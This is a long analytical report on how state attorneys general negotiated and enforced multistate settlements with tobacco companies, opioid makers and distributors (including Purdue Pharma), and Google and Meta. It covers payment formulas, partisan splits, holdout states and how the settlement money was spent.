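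For years the companies paid the disputed sums into a special account, which held the money until arbitrators ruled. Some states settled rather than wait, and Dohrman reports that they got back between 54 and 75 percent of the money held from 2004 to 2017. Colorado has settled its disputes through 2027, and the companies get a credit for a quarter of the calculated cut. That reduced the state's 2025 payment by $6.1 million, to $77.0 million. Other states held out longer. Washington collected more than $277 million from R.J. Reynolds and other companies and then about $66 million from Philip Morris, according to Seattle Medium's *Washington State To Receive $66 Million From Philip Morris*.

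### Why the settlement has lasted

Almost none of the officials who signed in 1998 remained in office for long, though Iowa's Tom Miller, a Democrat, stayed until January 2023. Successors from both parties have continued to enforce the agreement. When Virginia received its 2025 payment, its Republican attorney general, Jason Miyares, said his office remained committed to enforcement, CSP Daily News reported. Jay Jones, a Democrat, defeated him that November. In April 2026 Jones's office announced a payment of nearly $110 million and described the same enforcement duties (Virginia Attorney General, *Virginia Receives Nearly $110 Million for Its Diligent Enforcement*, 2026). The office of South Carolina's Republican attorney general, Alan Wilson, calls the settlement the largest financial recovery in legal history (South Carolina Attorney General, 2026).

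The payment formula is probably the main reason the settlement has lasted. An independent auditor calculates what each company owes, so payment doesn't depend on a decision by any attorney general. The market-share adjustment gives each new attorney general a financial reason to keep enforcing the escrow laws. It also gives the participating companies a reason to look for lapses, because a lapse can reduce what they owe.

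The terms that depended on an attorney general's initiative were weaker. The right to inspect company records on suspicion of a breach lasted seven years. The companies' duty to keep their internal documents online ended in June 2010. The advertising limits have no end date, but each state must detect breaches within its borders and ask its own court to punish them, and it may not enforce another state's consent judgment.

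Critics have also attacked the arrangement in court. The Competitive Enterprise Institute calls it a cartel because the escrow laws raise costs for small rivals of the companies that signed. A federal appeals court rejected such a challenge in 2010. The criticism still has some merit, since the terms that made the deal durable also protect the market position of the companies the states had sued.

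### The private lawyers

Scruggs and the other private lawyers took the cases for a share of any recovery, so they bore the risk of losing. That suited Moore, whose legislature was reluctant to pay for the suit. The companies eventually paid the fees separately from the money for the states. In December 1998 arbitrators awarded $8.2 billion to the lawyers for Florida, Mississippi and Texas. The Competitive Enterprise Institute estimates the total fees for all the suits at $13 billion.

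Whether the $13 billion in lawyers' fees was too much depends on the comparison. It is about 5 percent of the $246 billion that all 50 states then expected over 25 years, far below the third that private clients commonly pay. The share looks larger for the three early states, whose lawyers received more than a fifth of the roughly $40 billion that the four separate settlements were worth together. Even though the fees were paid separately, some of that money might otherwise have gone to the states, because a company bargaining over a settlement cares about its total cost.

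Critics also objected to who received the fees. Moore had hired a friend, and the fees went to a profession that gave heavily to Democrats. Attorneys general of both parties still hire contingency-fee counsel, private lawyers who work for a share of the recovery.

### Dependence on the money

The contract bars the companies from lobbying for settlement money to be spent on anything unrelated to tobacco or health, but it does not require the states to spend it on those purposes. Kentucky gives half its payment to agriculture and sets none aside for tobacco prevention, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*. Colorado spends most of its payment on health and children's programmes, with nurses' home visits the largest item.

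Colorado also spends most of each payment before it arrives. Dohrman reports that for programmes in the 2025–26 fiscal year, the state used $22.0 million from the April 2025 payment and counted on $53.8 million from the payment due in April 2026, with an advance from its general fund to cover the wait. Other governments borrowed from investors. In 2000 a county in New York State sold its rights to the payments to a corporation, which paid for them by issuing bonds and was still selling new ones in 2014. Such a sale gives a government its money at once, but it also creates bondholders who lose money if smokers quit faster than expected.

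The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children* reports that states will spend $728.6 million on preventing smoking and helping people quit in fiscal 2026, or 3.4 percent of their revenue from the settlement and cigarette taxes. This spending is 22 percent of what the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends, and only Maine meets the recommended level. It equals about 10 percent of the settlement money alone, which the Campaign's *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue* puts at $7 billion. States spent $749.7 million in fiscal 2002, according to the Campaign's *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*, so spending has fallen by almost half after inflation.

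An episode in 2003 is better evidence of capture than low spending on prevention, which might only show that legislators had other priorities. In 2003, attorneys general themselves went to court over a tobacco company's finances. That March, Nicholas Byron, a judge in Madison County, Illinois, ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond to guarantee that it could pay if it lost. Philip Morris warned that it might then miss its $2.6 billion payment to the states, due on 15 April. Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids called the warning a "blackmail threat", according to KFF Health News' *$12B Bond Could Affect Philip Morris Settlement Payments*.

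On 7 April, 37 attorneys general asked the judge to set a bond that would not endanger the payments. CBS News counted 33 states among them, and the rest were territories. Drew Edmondson, Oklahoma's Democratic attorney general and NAAG's president, said that many states had already written the money into their budgets, according to the Associated Press' *Judge asked to lower tobacco bond in Illinois lawsuit* (2003). California, New York and Illinois, which had Democratic attorneys general, did not sign, and neither did Texas and Florida, which had Republicans, so party does not explain who stayed out. Illinois may have stayed out because it stood to receive the verdict's $3 billion in punitive damages. Texas and Florida had their own settlements.

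Christine Gregoire, Washington's Democratic attorney general, defended the brief. In a release from her office, she denied that it was meant "to bail out big tobacco" and said that she was protecting taxpayers from smokers' health costs. The brief also asked for a bond large enough to protect the Illinois smokers. The attorneys general had threatened to sue Philip Morris if it missed the payment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Slashes Philip Morris’ Appeal Bond*, but on this question they sided with the company because of the revenue.

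Byron cut the bond to $6.8 billion. An appeals court overruled him in July, and the Illinois Supreme Court restored the lower figure in September, according to KFF Health News' *Illinois Supreme Court Lowers Philip Morris USA Appeal Bond*. The same court threw out the verdict in 2005.

Defenders of the settlement point to the fall in smoking, from 23.3 percent of adults in 2000 to 10.8 percent in 2023 (American Lung Association, 2026). By NAAG's count, the total US cigarette market, including companies outside the settlement, shrank from 442 billion cigarettes in 1999 to 216 billion in 2021. If the states had put their settlement income above everything else, they would have tried to keep sales up, and these figures show little sign that they tried or succeeded.

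It is harder to establish from national figures how much of the decline the settlement caused, because states also raised their own cigarette taxes over the same years and Dohrman attributes part of the recent drop in sales to e-cigarettes. The settlement's clearest effect was on price. The leading companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack as the deal was signed, and higher prices reduce smoking, especially among the young. The economist Kip Viscusi argued in *Smoke-Filled Rooms* (2002) that the payments amount to a cigarette tax that no legislature passed, paid mostly by smokers.

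## Opioids: the party split over Purdue Pharma

In the 1990s attorneys general disagreed about whether to sue the tobacco companies. Two decades later, nearly every state was willing to sue the companies that made and sold opioids, painkillers that can cause addiction and fatal overdoses, but the attorneys general disagreed about what to accept in return for dropping their cases. Attorneys general from both parties signed settlements worth about $26 billion with three drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson. In 2019 they split almost entirely by party over an offer from Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin. A national settlement with Purdue did not take effect until May 2026.

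### The settlements that both parties signed

Governments accused McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, which distribute drugs to pharmacies, of lax controls that let painkillers reach illegal buyers. They accused Johnson & Johnson of playing down the risk of addiction. In settlements announced in July 2021, the distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years and Johnson & Johnson up to $5 billion over no more than nine, according to the settlements' official website (National Opioid Settlement, 2024). The distributors also agreed to pool their shipping records to spot suspicious orders, and Johnson & Johnson agreed not to sell opioids for ten years.

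By February 2022, 46 of the 49 eligible states had joined the distributors' settlement, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Three Major Drug Distributors Reach $19.5-Bn Opioid Settlement*. The three that stayed out were Alabama and Oklahoma, which had Republican attorneys general, and Washington, which had a Democratic one. PBS reported that the few states outside the settlements mostly had deals of their own or were preparing for trial.

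A settlement with a state is worth less to a company if the state's cities and counties can go on suing, and some 2,000 local governments had sued opioid companies. The distributors' agreement therefore pays states to bring them in. Wayne County Circuit Court's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal of Settling Distributors with Prejudice* (2022), the Michigan version, includes the formula. A state receives 55 percent of its full amount whatever its local governments do. The other 45 percent depends on four incentive payments:

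- Payment A, worth 40 percent, goes to a state that has closed off lawsuits by its local governments. The state can pass a law barring such suits, or get every local government that has sued, and every large one that has not, to sign the settlement.
- Payment B, worth up to 25 percent, is for states that miss Payment A. It depends on how much of the population of the suing localities has signed up, and a state below 85 percent gets nothing.
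- Payment C, worth up to 15 percent, is also for states that miss Payment A. It counts localities of more than 30,000 people that have not sued as well as those that have, and starts at 60 percent.
- Payment D, worth 5 percent, begins in the sixth year. A state loses it if a new local lawsuit survives for more than six months after a judge refuses to dismiss it.

A state that signs up 90 percent of the population on both measures gets 40 percent of Payment B and 60 percent of Payment C, which are worth 10 and 9 percent of the full amount. With the base payments and Payment D, it collects 79 percent of the full amount, so it loses about a fifth of the money by missing a tenth of the population.

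These payments also make the settlement more durable. In 2022, Michigan passed a law barring local suits. If a later legislature repealed it, the state would lose Payment A unless it qualified in another way, so new officials have a financial reason to keep the law. The companies could also withdraw if too few states or localities joined, according to National Opioid Settlement (2022). Neither party had enough states to satisfy the companies alone, which probably encouraged attorneys general to recruit colleagues from the other party.

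Josh Stein, then North Carolina's Democratic attorney general, was a lead negotiator of these settlements. He had refused Purdue's offer two years earlier.

### The 2019 offer

In September 2019 Purdue proposed to file for bankruptcy and become a public-benefit trust whose profits would go to the governments suing it. Its owners, members of the Sackler family, would give up control and pay roughly $3 billion of their own money, GBH (2019) reported. Stateline's *Purdue Reaches Tentative Global Settlement, But Not All States Are On Board* (2019) put the whole package at up to $12 billion, though critics doubted it would be worth close to that much. The Sacklers had taken about $11 billion out of the company, according to ABI's *Supreme Court Reverses Purdue*.

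An Associated Press (2019) list from 11 October shows 24 states accepting the offer, and 24 states and the District of Columbia refusing it. Of those that accepted, 21 had Republican attorneys general. The other three, Michigan, Mississippi and New Mexico, had Democrats. New Mexico later stayed out of the Meta settlement. Of those that refused, 23 had Democratic attorneys general and two, Idaho and New Hampshire, had Republicans. Kentucky and Oklahoma had already settled with Purdue on their own.

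This split is very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 49 offices that had to choose, 23 were Republican and 26 Democratic. If 24 of them had accepted at random, the group would have included at least 21 Republicans about once in 95 million draws.

Republicans mostly argued that settling now was better than years of litigation. Dave Yost of Ohio called the settlement the best deal available and said it would pay for treatment. Democrats mostly argued that the money was too little and that the Sacklers were escaping responsibility. Stein's complaint was narrower, and was partly about whether the money would arrive. He told the Associated Press that almost every state would agree if the family guaranteed its payment in full, and that the family had refused.

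### Other explanations for the split

The size of each state's claim does little to explain which states accepted the settlement. Texas and Florida accepted, while California and New York refused. Ohio and West Virginia, which had some of the country's highest overdose death rates, accepted, but Delaware and New Hampshire, which also had very high rates, refused.

A state's legal position may have mattered more. GBH reported that some states that accepted needed cash quickly, while others had laws that made it hard to sue the Sacklers individually. Michigan was one of the few states that had not sued Purdue, so it had less to give up. These differences could explain some states' decisions, but they could explain the whole pattern only if they followed party lines very closely.

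Purdue and the Sacklers also had better access to Republicans. Luther Strange, a former attorney general of Alabama who led the Republican Attorneys General Association until 2017, was working for members of the family. He attended the association's summer 2019 meeting and sounded out its members about a settlement, according to the Associated Press' *States Split by Party on Accepting Purdue Pharma Settlement* (2019). Purdue had given the association more than $680,000 between 2014 and 2018, and about $210,000 to its Democratic counterpart. Strange had also argued publicly against the public nuisance claims in opioid suits, warning that governments would use them on almost any social issue.

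This looks like attempted capture, but it does not show that any votes changed as a result. Republicans who sued drug companies already faced pressure from their own side. Mike Hunter, Oklahoma's Republican attorney general, won $270 million from Purdue and barely survived a primary in which his challenger attacked him for hiring outside lawyers for opioid litigation. Democrats also had political reasons to refuse Purdue's offer. Paul Nolette, whose database of multistate suits was mentioned earlier, told the Associated Press that a backlash over earlier foreclosure settlements had made Democrats wary of seeming to accept too little. Tom Miller, Iowa's Democratic attorney general, refused the offer but called it a close decision. He expected the parties to keep working together on other opioid companies, as they did in the $26 billion settlements.

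### From 25 refusals to none

The refusing group shrank in steps while the Sacklers' offer grew.

| Date | Sackler cash on offer | Democrats refusing | Republicans refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | about $3 billion | 23 | 2 |
| July 2021 | $4.325 billion | 9 | 1 |
| March 2022 | $5.5 to $6 billion | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | $6.5 to $7 billion | 0 | 0 |

By mid-2021 the offer had nearly reached its full $4.325 billion, and all 25 offices still refused it. A court-appointed mediator then persuaded 15 of them to accept. *Mediator's Report* (Chapman, 2021) lists them as 14 states with Democratic attorneys general, plus Idaho. They got only $50 million in extra cash, about 1 percent of the total, and earlier payment of another $50 million. The other terms were more substantial. Purdue would publish tens of millions of documents, including some of its lawyers' confidential advice, and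 the Sacklers could not put their name on charitable gifts until they had paid in full and left the opioid business worldwide.

Letitia James, New York's Democratic attorney general, was among those who switched. Her office's *Attorney General James Helps Shut Down Purdue Pharma* (2021) gave faster payment and an end to years of delay as reasons. The bankruptcy court approved the plan in September 2021, with support from the attorneys general of 43 states and territories, according to Purdue Pharma.

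Eight states and the District of Columbia appealed, all with Democratic attorneys general. New Hampshire also refused the plan but did not appeal. The nine objected that the plan would free the Sacklers, who had not filed for bankruptcy, from opioid claims even if the people or governments holding those claims had not agreed. The US Trustee, which oversees bankruptcies for the US Justice Department, objected for the same reason. In December 2021 a federal district judge agreed and overturned the plan.

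Before that ruling, the Sacklers could hope to bind the nine without their consent. The ruling gave the nine a credible threat, and within three months they got much more than the 15 had. *Mediator's Fourth Interim Report* (Chapman, 2022) describes the new deal, which added $1.175 billion in committed cash and up to $500 million more if the family's other companies sold for enough. The Sacklers also agreed to let museums and universities remove the family's name from buildings and programmes.

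The division of the new money had little to do with how much harm each state suffered, so it reflects the nine states' power to block the plan. Of the $1.175 billion, $1 billion was to arrive over 18 years. The deal credited Delaware and California with $112.2 million each from this $1 billion, although California has almost 40 times as many people. Most of the $1 billion, $723 million, was to go into a common trust and be distributed under the plan, so states that had accepted the offer in 2019 would also have benefited from the nine's refusal. The nine and New Hampshire would have had the remaining $277 million to spend on the opioid crisis in their own states.

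They never received it. The nine dropped their objections, but the US Trustee took the case to the Supreme Court. The states had promised in their deal not to file a brief on the main question there. California, Connecticut and Oregon told the Court that they would stay silent on that question but that their view of the law had not changed (California Attorney General, 2023).

On 27 June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* that bankruptcy law does not allow a plan to release people who are not bankrupt from claims without the claimants' consent, according to SCOTUSblog's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* Justice Kavanaugh's dissent stressed the "rare consensus" of all 50 states' attorneys general behind the deal, Law&Crime reported. He warned that victims and governments might now recover nothing.

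The Sacklers instead raised their offer again. In January 2025 the New York Attorney General (2025) announced a $7.4 billion settlement in principle, including about $900 million from Purdue. The settlement barred the Sacklers from selling opioids in the United States and the company from marketing them. By June, 55 attorneys general had signed, representing every eligible state and territory, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Secures $21 Million from Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family*. Both parties now wanted credit, and the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Paxton Establishes Legal Framework* gives Ken Paxton, a Republican, a leading role.

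A bankruptcy judge approved the plan in November 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026. The Sacklers paid $1.5 billion that day and owe $500 million in May 2027, $500 million in 2028 and $400 million in 2029, according to KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect*. The rest is due in later years. A new company, Knoa Pharma, has taken over Purdue's business. Individual victims will receive up to $865 million, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* by Davis Polk, Purdue's law firm.

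### Did refusing pay?

The split can be read as having increased the settlement, because the Sacklers had to win over a group of states that would not sign, or as having delayed money for treatment while people were dying. In 2020 alone, 93,000 Americans died of overdoses, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Summary of State/Subdivision Agreements with Johnson & Johnson* (2021).

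The sums are hard to compare directly because a dollar in 2040 is worth less than a dollar in 2022. A common adjustment gives each payment its value in 2026, by adding interest to earlier payments and subtracting it from later ones:

value in 2026 = sum of [payment in year t × (1 + r)^(2026 − t)]

Here r is the yearly interest rate. The table uses 5 percent, somewhat more than most states pay to borrow, and 10 percent, for readers who think early money for a health crisis is worth much more than late money. It includes only the Sacklers' committed cash and assumes equal yearly payments where exact dates are missing.

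| Deal | Face value | Payment years | Value in 2026 at 5% | Value in 2026 at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 offer | $3.0 billion | 2020–2026 | $3.5 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 2021 plan | $4.325 billion | 2022–2031 | $4.3 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 2022 deal | $5.5 billion | 2022–2039 | $5.3 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Final plan | $6.5 billion | 2026–2040 | $5.1 billion | $4.3 billion |

The 2022 deal was worth about $1 billion more than the 2021 plan at either rate, an increase the nine secured by winning in court. In the 2021 mediation, refusal by 25 states had added only $50 million. The earlier rise, from about $3 billion to more than $4 billion, came while all 25 were refusing, but it was not due to the states alone, because other creditors were also bargaining with the family in those two years.

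The final plan has the largest face value, but it is worth less than the 2022 deal would have been if payments had started on time. The difference is about $200 million at a 5 percent discount rate and about $1 billion at 10 percent. Compared with the 2021 plan, the final plan is worth about $800 million more at 5 percent and no more at 10 percent. Years of delay offset much of the gain from the higher offers.

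The holdouts probably caused only a small part of that delay. The US Trustee kept fighting the release after every state had agreed in 2022, so there is little reason to think it would have accepted a similar one in 2019 or 2021. The Trustee was also appealing during the six months between the plan's approval in September 2021 and the nine states' agreement. The 2024 ruling then forced everyone to negotiate again. The holdouts' refusal may have lengthened the first two years of the bankruptcy, but a case with so many creditors would have been slow anyway.

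The delay still did harm. Under the 2021 plan, the Sacklers would have paid roughly $430 million a year from 2022. That is about 12 percent of what governments spent or committed from all opioid settlements in 2025, and it would have been a larger share in earlier years, when other companies were paying less. Individual victims had more reason than governments to object to the delay, because the national settlements with other companies pay governments and don't cover private claims. How many lives earlier payments to governments would have saved depends on how well they would have spent the money.

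### What the states did with the money

The opioid negotiators wrote spending rules that the tobacco settlement had lacked. The distributors' agreement requires at least 85 percent of the money to go to opioid remediation, which means treating and preventing addiction and dealing with its other effects. State agreements on dividing the money must reserve at least 70 percent for future work rather than repaying past costs. Some later settlements kept the 85 percent minimum, but those with the pharmacy chains Walgreens and CVS and the grocer Kroger raised it to 95 percent or slightly more, according to the Michigan Association of Counties' *National Opioid Settlements Reporting and Spending Requirements* (2025). The list of remediation uses attached to the agreement, copied in the State of Indiana's *List of Opioid Remediation Uses* (2022), gives priority to uses such as naloxone, a drug that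 reverses overdoses, and medication for addiction.

These rules are hard to enforce. The 85 percent minimum applies to the 18 years as a whole, not to each year, so a state that falls short now can promise to make up the difference later. A government may spend some of the money on other things if it reports them, and it decides for itself which spending counts as other. Where a state has no arrangement of its own, the agreement requires an advisory committee, which can only make recommendations. To enforce the rules, an attorney general might have to act against state agencies or counties, some of which helped to win the money.

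*Dubious Buys Raise Alarm Over Local Control of Opioid Cash* (Pattani, 2026) reports that governments spent or committed about $3.7 billion in opioid settlement money in 2025. Pattani worked with the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health and the charity Shatterproof to examine about 17,500 expenditures. Large amounts went to addiction treatment and recovery housing. Other spending had little to do with addiction, including $150,000 for street lighting in Camden, New Jersey, and $36,200 for a pickleball court in Gilmer County, West Virginia. Programmes for babies exposed to drugs in the womb and programmes that supply clean syringes each received less than 1 percent, although most settlements list both as core strategies.

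The odd purchases are small. The four that open Pattani's article come to about $400,000, or 0.01 percent of the year's total. Large-scale spending on ordinary government functions is a bigger concern. *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash* (Pattani, Zuraw and Botic, 2026) reports that Louisiana gives its sheriffs 20 percent of its settlement money, and that they have spent millions on police equipment and technology. In Washington, D.C., one of the nine holdouts, the 2027 budget set off a dispute over whether settlement money should pay for existing services and so free up tax revenue (Spears and Pattani, 2026, *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation's Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money*). Paying for existing services can meet the 85 percent rule without adding any treatment.

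It is also unclear who is responsible for checking how the money is spent. *Leadership Vacuum* (Pattani, 2026) reports that state agencies in New York have passed responsibility for oversight to one another. Even so, the opioid rules have directed far more of the money to its stated purpose than the tobacco settlement did. The cases of doubtful spending come from both Republican-run and Democratic-run states. New York and the District of Columbia refused Purdue's first offer, but that did not make them noticeably better at supervising the money they received.

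## Technology companies: privacy and child-safety settlements

Nearly every state with a claim against Purdue ended up in the same bankruptcy, so the attorneys general who refused the company's offer could still change what the other states received. Technology companies are solvent, and an attorney general who thinks a joint settlement is too small can sue or settle alone. Texas has done so repeatedly. Its privacy settlements with Meta and Google were worth far more per resident than the joint settlement 40 other states reached with Google. But when 47 states settled with Meta in August 2026 over harm to young users, Texas settled separately the same day and apparently got no more per resident than they did.

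### Privacy: 40 states together and Texas alone

In 2018 the Associated Press reported that Google kept recording where people went after they had switched off a setting called Location History. A second setting, on by default, also collected location data. Forty attorneys general investigated, led by Ellen Rosenblum of Oregon, a Democrat, and Doug Peterson of Nebraska, the Republican who also helped lead the larger antitrust group against Google. In November 2022 Google agreed to pay their states $391.5 million. It also agreed to show users more information whenever they turn a location setting on or off, to put the key facts about tracking where users will see them, and to publish a page explaining what location data it collects.

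Texas was not in this group. Ken Paxton had sued Google over location tracking in January 2022, on the same day as the attorneys general of Indiana, Washington and the District of Columbia, who each filed in their own courts. He later added claims about Google's private browsing mode and its collection of face scans and voiceprints. Google settled all of these claims in May 2025 for $1.375 billion. A year earlier, Meta had agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over a Facebook feature that recognised faces in photographs and suggested whom to tag.

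The table compares these sums with four other states' separate settlements over Google's location tracking, using populations from the 2020 census.

| Settlement | Amount | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| 40 states and Google, location (2022) | $391.5 million | $1.67 |
| California and Google, location (2023) | $93 million | $2.35 |
| Indiana and Google, location (2022) | $20 million | $2.95 |
| Washington and Google, location (2023) | $39.9 million | $5.18 |
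| Arizona and Google, location (2022) | $85 million | $11.89 |
| Texas and Google, location and two other matters (2025) | $1.375 billion | $47 |
| Texas and Meta, face recognition (2024) | $1.4 billion | $48 |

The four states that settled the Google location claims alone each received more per resident than the 40 that settled together. Arizona and Indiana had Republican attorneys general and California and Washington had Democrats, so party doesn't explain which states settled alone. Suing first may have helped, since Arizona, Indiana and Washington had sued Google before settling, while California, which received the least per resident of the four, had only investigated.

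Texas's much larger settlements are probably due more to its laws than to its decision to act alone. Its law on biometric data, such as face scans, allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and few other states have a similar law. Illinois does, and its law also lets residents sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action brought by Illinois users, not by an attorney general, over the same tagging feature. That is about $51 per state resident, slightly more than Texas got per resident.

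Texas's settlements also imposed few new rules on the companies. Meta had announced the end of its face-recognition feature in 2021, before Paxton sued, and Google said that its settlement required no further product changes. The 40 states' smaller settlement with Google did change what users saw on their screens. Google had little reason to build a separate version for Texas, so Texans probably benefited from terms that other states had negotiated. If every large state settled separately, as Texas did, the remaining states would have less leverage to negotiate common rules, because a state like Vermont, with about 640,000 residents, cannot threaten penalties on the scale that Texas can.

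### The case against Meta

The Meta case began in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health, especially girls'. More than 40 attorneys general sued in October 2023. Most of them filed a joint federal complaint on 24 October, according to the *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), in which the two sides later asked the court to approve their settlement. Nine others sued in their own states' courts (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

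AEI sorts the states' allegations into three groups:

- Meta misled the public about the risks of its platforms.
- It used features that led young people to use them compulsively, which the states called an unfair business practice.
- It collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, in breach of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.

The third claim helps explain why the states could sue together in one federal court, which they could not do in the General Motors case. Congress authorized state attorneys general to enforce the children's privacy law themselves.

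In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case before trial. JURIST reports that she found that disputes about deception, harmful design and Meta's knowledge of its under-age users needed a trial. She also ruled that if the children's privacy law applied, Meta had not met the law's notice and consent requirements.

The trial began in Oakland on 18 August with four test states. California, Colorado and New Jersey had Democratic attorneys general, and Kentucky had a Republican one. According to AEI, the four states wanted about $200 billion in penalties as well as changes to the platforms. Meta said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought unlikely or impossible. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began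 his testimony on 25 August, and the jury had not yet heard from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

The two sides announced their settlement the next day. They filed their joint motion on 26 August, and the judge signed the consent judgment the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Advocacy groups that disliked the terms therefore had almost no time to object in court.

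The signatories closely matched the party balance among attorneys general. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and Puerto Rico. Leaving out the territories, 25 of the 27 Republican attorneys general and 23 of the 24 Democrats signed. One of the Democrats, Jay Jones of Virginia, had inherited his state's case from a Republican. The Republican attorneys general of Florida and Texas and the Democratic attorney general of New Mexico did not sign.

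### What Meta agreed to do

Most of the new rules cover users under 18 of Facebook and Instagram. According to the California Attorney General, Meta must:

- limit teenagers to two hours a day and shut them out from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restriction
- block notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours
- hide the number of likes and reactions
- ban image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
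- offer a feed that does not use an algorithm to choose posts for the user
- respond within six hours to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content

The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. A breach would be contempt of court, whereas previously a state would have had to bring a new consumer protection case and prove the deception.

These rules work only if Meta can tell who is a teenager. Within a year, the company must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults at set levels of accuracy, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

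Meta will pay the states about $12 billion over ten years. If its main rivals accept similar duties, it will pay about $5.3 billion more and tighten two of the limits on teenagers.

| Term | Now | If rivals accept similar duties |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for teenagers | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night block | midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Meta's total payment | about $12 billion | up to $17.1 billion |

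The rivals can meet the condition by settling with the states, by becoming subject to a law that imposes equivalent duties, or by complying voluntarily in a verifiable way. They would also have to pay, though accounts differ on how much. Ortutay and Chan report that Google, which owns YouTube, and TikTok would split a sum equal to Meta's extra payment, while AEI reports that each would contribute about $5.3 billion. Bansal and Hendrix also list Snap among the companies that must accept the duties.

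A new competitor could undo the arrangement, because the condition could lapse if a similar app gained at least five million teenage users who spent at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row. The cigarette companies also worried about competitors outside their settlement. The states responded with escrow laws for every company that had not signed, and states that failed to enforce those laws lost money. Under the Meta settlement, the states keep their $12 billion even if the rivals don't sign up, and they gain more if the rivals do.

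The settlement also differs from the tobacco one in that Meta's payments don't shrink if teenagers use Instagram less, so the states have no financial interest in keeping them on it.

Two equal-treatment clauses link Meta's terms to later settlements. If a state settles comparable claims against another company on easier terms, it must give Meta the same terms. If Meta accepts stricter terms with any of the states, the other states get them within 30 days. The first clause gives a newly elected attorney general a reason not to offer Google or TikTok a lenient settlement, because the state would also have to ease its terms for Meta. But it could encourage an attorney general who wanted to help the whole industry, since one lenient settlement would loosen the rules for two companies.

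### Which terms can outlast an election

Most of Meta's obligations run for ten years, and its yearly payments are due regardless of who holds office. Because the obligations are part of a court order, a newly elected attorney general could stop enforcing them but could not change them without a judge's approval. The other participating governments can also enforce the judgment, so Meta could not rely on one friendly attorney general to avoid it.

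An auditor and a committee of attorneys general's offices will check whether Meta complies. According to Bansal and Hendrix, the committee can have at most six offices and must include both political parties. The committee and Meta choose the auditor together. The auditor can examine the company's systems, raw data and internal documents, question its staff, and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it.

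The bipartisan rule matters most after an election that goes badly for one party. If an office changed hands, a committee of three Democrats and three Republicans might become four and two, but the smaller side would still see the auditor's findings. A single-party committee could let the audits become a formality without the other party knowing. Committee members are not obliged to act, however, and small offices have limited staff to read technical reports.

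Three features weaken the audits. The auditor's recommendations are binding only if they concern a material weakness. The auditor will check compliance for only the first five of the ten years, according to *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026), so the states will have to find later breaches themselves. The states have to keep the full reports confidential, as Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social media, told Bansal and Hendrix.

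Confidentiality probably threatens durability more than the other weaknesses do. A newly elected attorney general who ignored a bad audit would face little criticism if voters and journalists could not read it. JURIST reports that the public will get summaries of the findings, which helps, but a summary may leave out the figures that show whether a safeguard works. The opioid settlements had a similar problem, because governments could decide which of their spending counted as treating addiction.

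### New Mexico, Texas and Florida

New Mexico was the first state to take Meta to trial, and it did so alone. The state's lawyer told the jury that Meta put profits ahead of safety, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. In March 2026 the jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set a penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. In August a judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, for a total of $942 million.

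Per resident, New Mexico's award is about ten times what the joint settlement guarantees.

| Government | Amount | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, guaranteed | $12 billion | $43 |
| The same governments, if rivals accept similar duties | $17.1 billion | $61 |
| Texas, separate settlement | more than $1 billion | at least $34 |
| New Mexico, court awards | $942 million | $445 |

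New Mexico may never collect all of the awards, because Meta plans to appeal. The company also threatened in April to withdraw its apps from the state, according to Gioino. But at $43 a resident, New Mexico's guaranteed share of the joint settlement would have been about $90 million. If its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects to keep more than a tenth of the awards, refusing the settlement was the better financial choice.

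Torrez told Gioino he had hoped the national settlement would match the protections New Mexico won in court. He named two that it lacks: a direct ban on romantic and sexualised conversations between AI chatbots and minors, and stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages. He still called the settlement real progress and praised the attorneys general of both parties who negotiated it. The clause that extends stricter terms from one state to the others probably does not cover New Mexico's terms, because a court imposed them without Meta's agreement.

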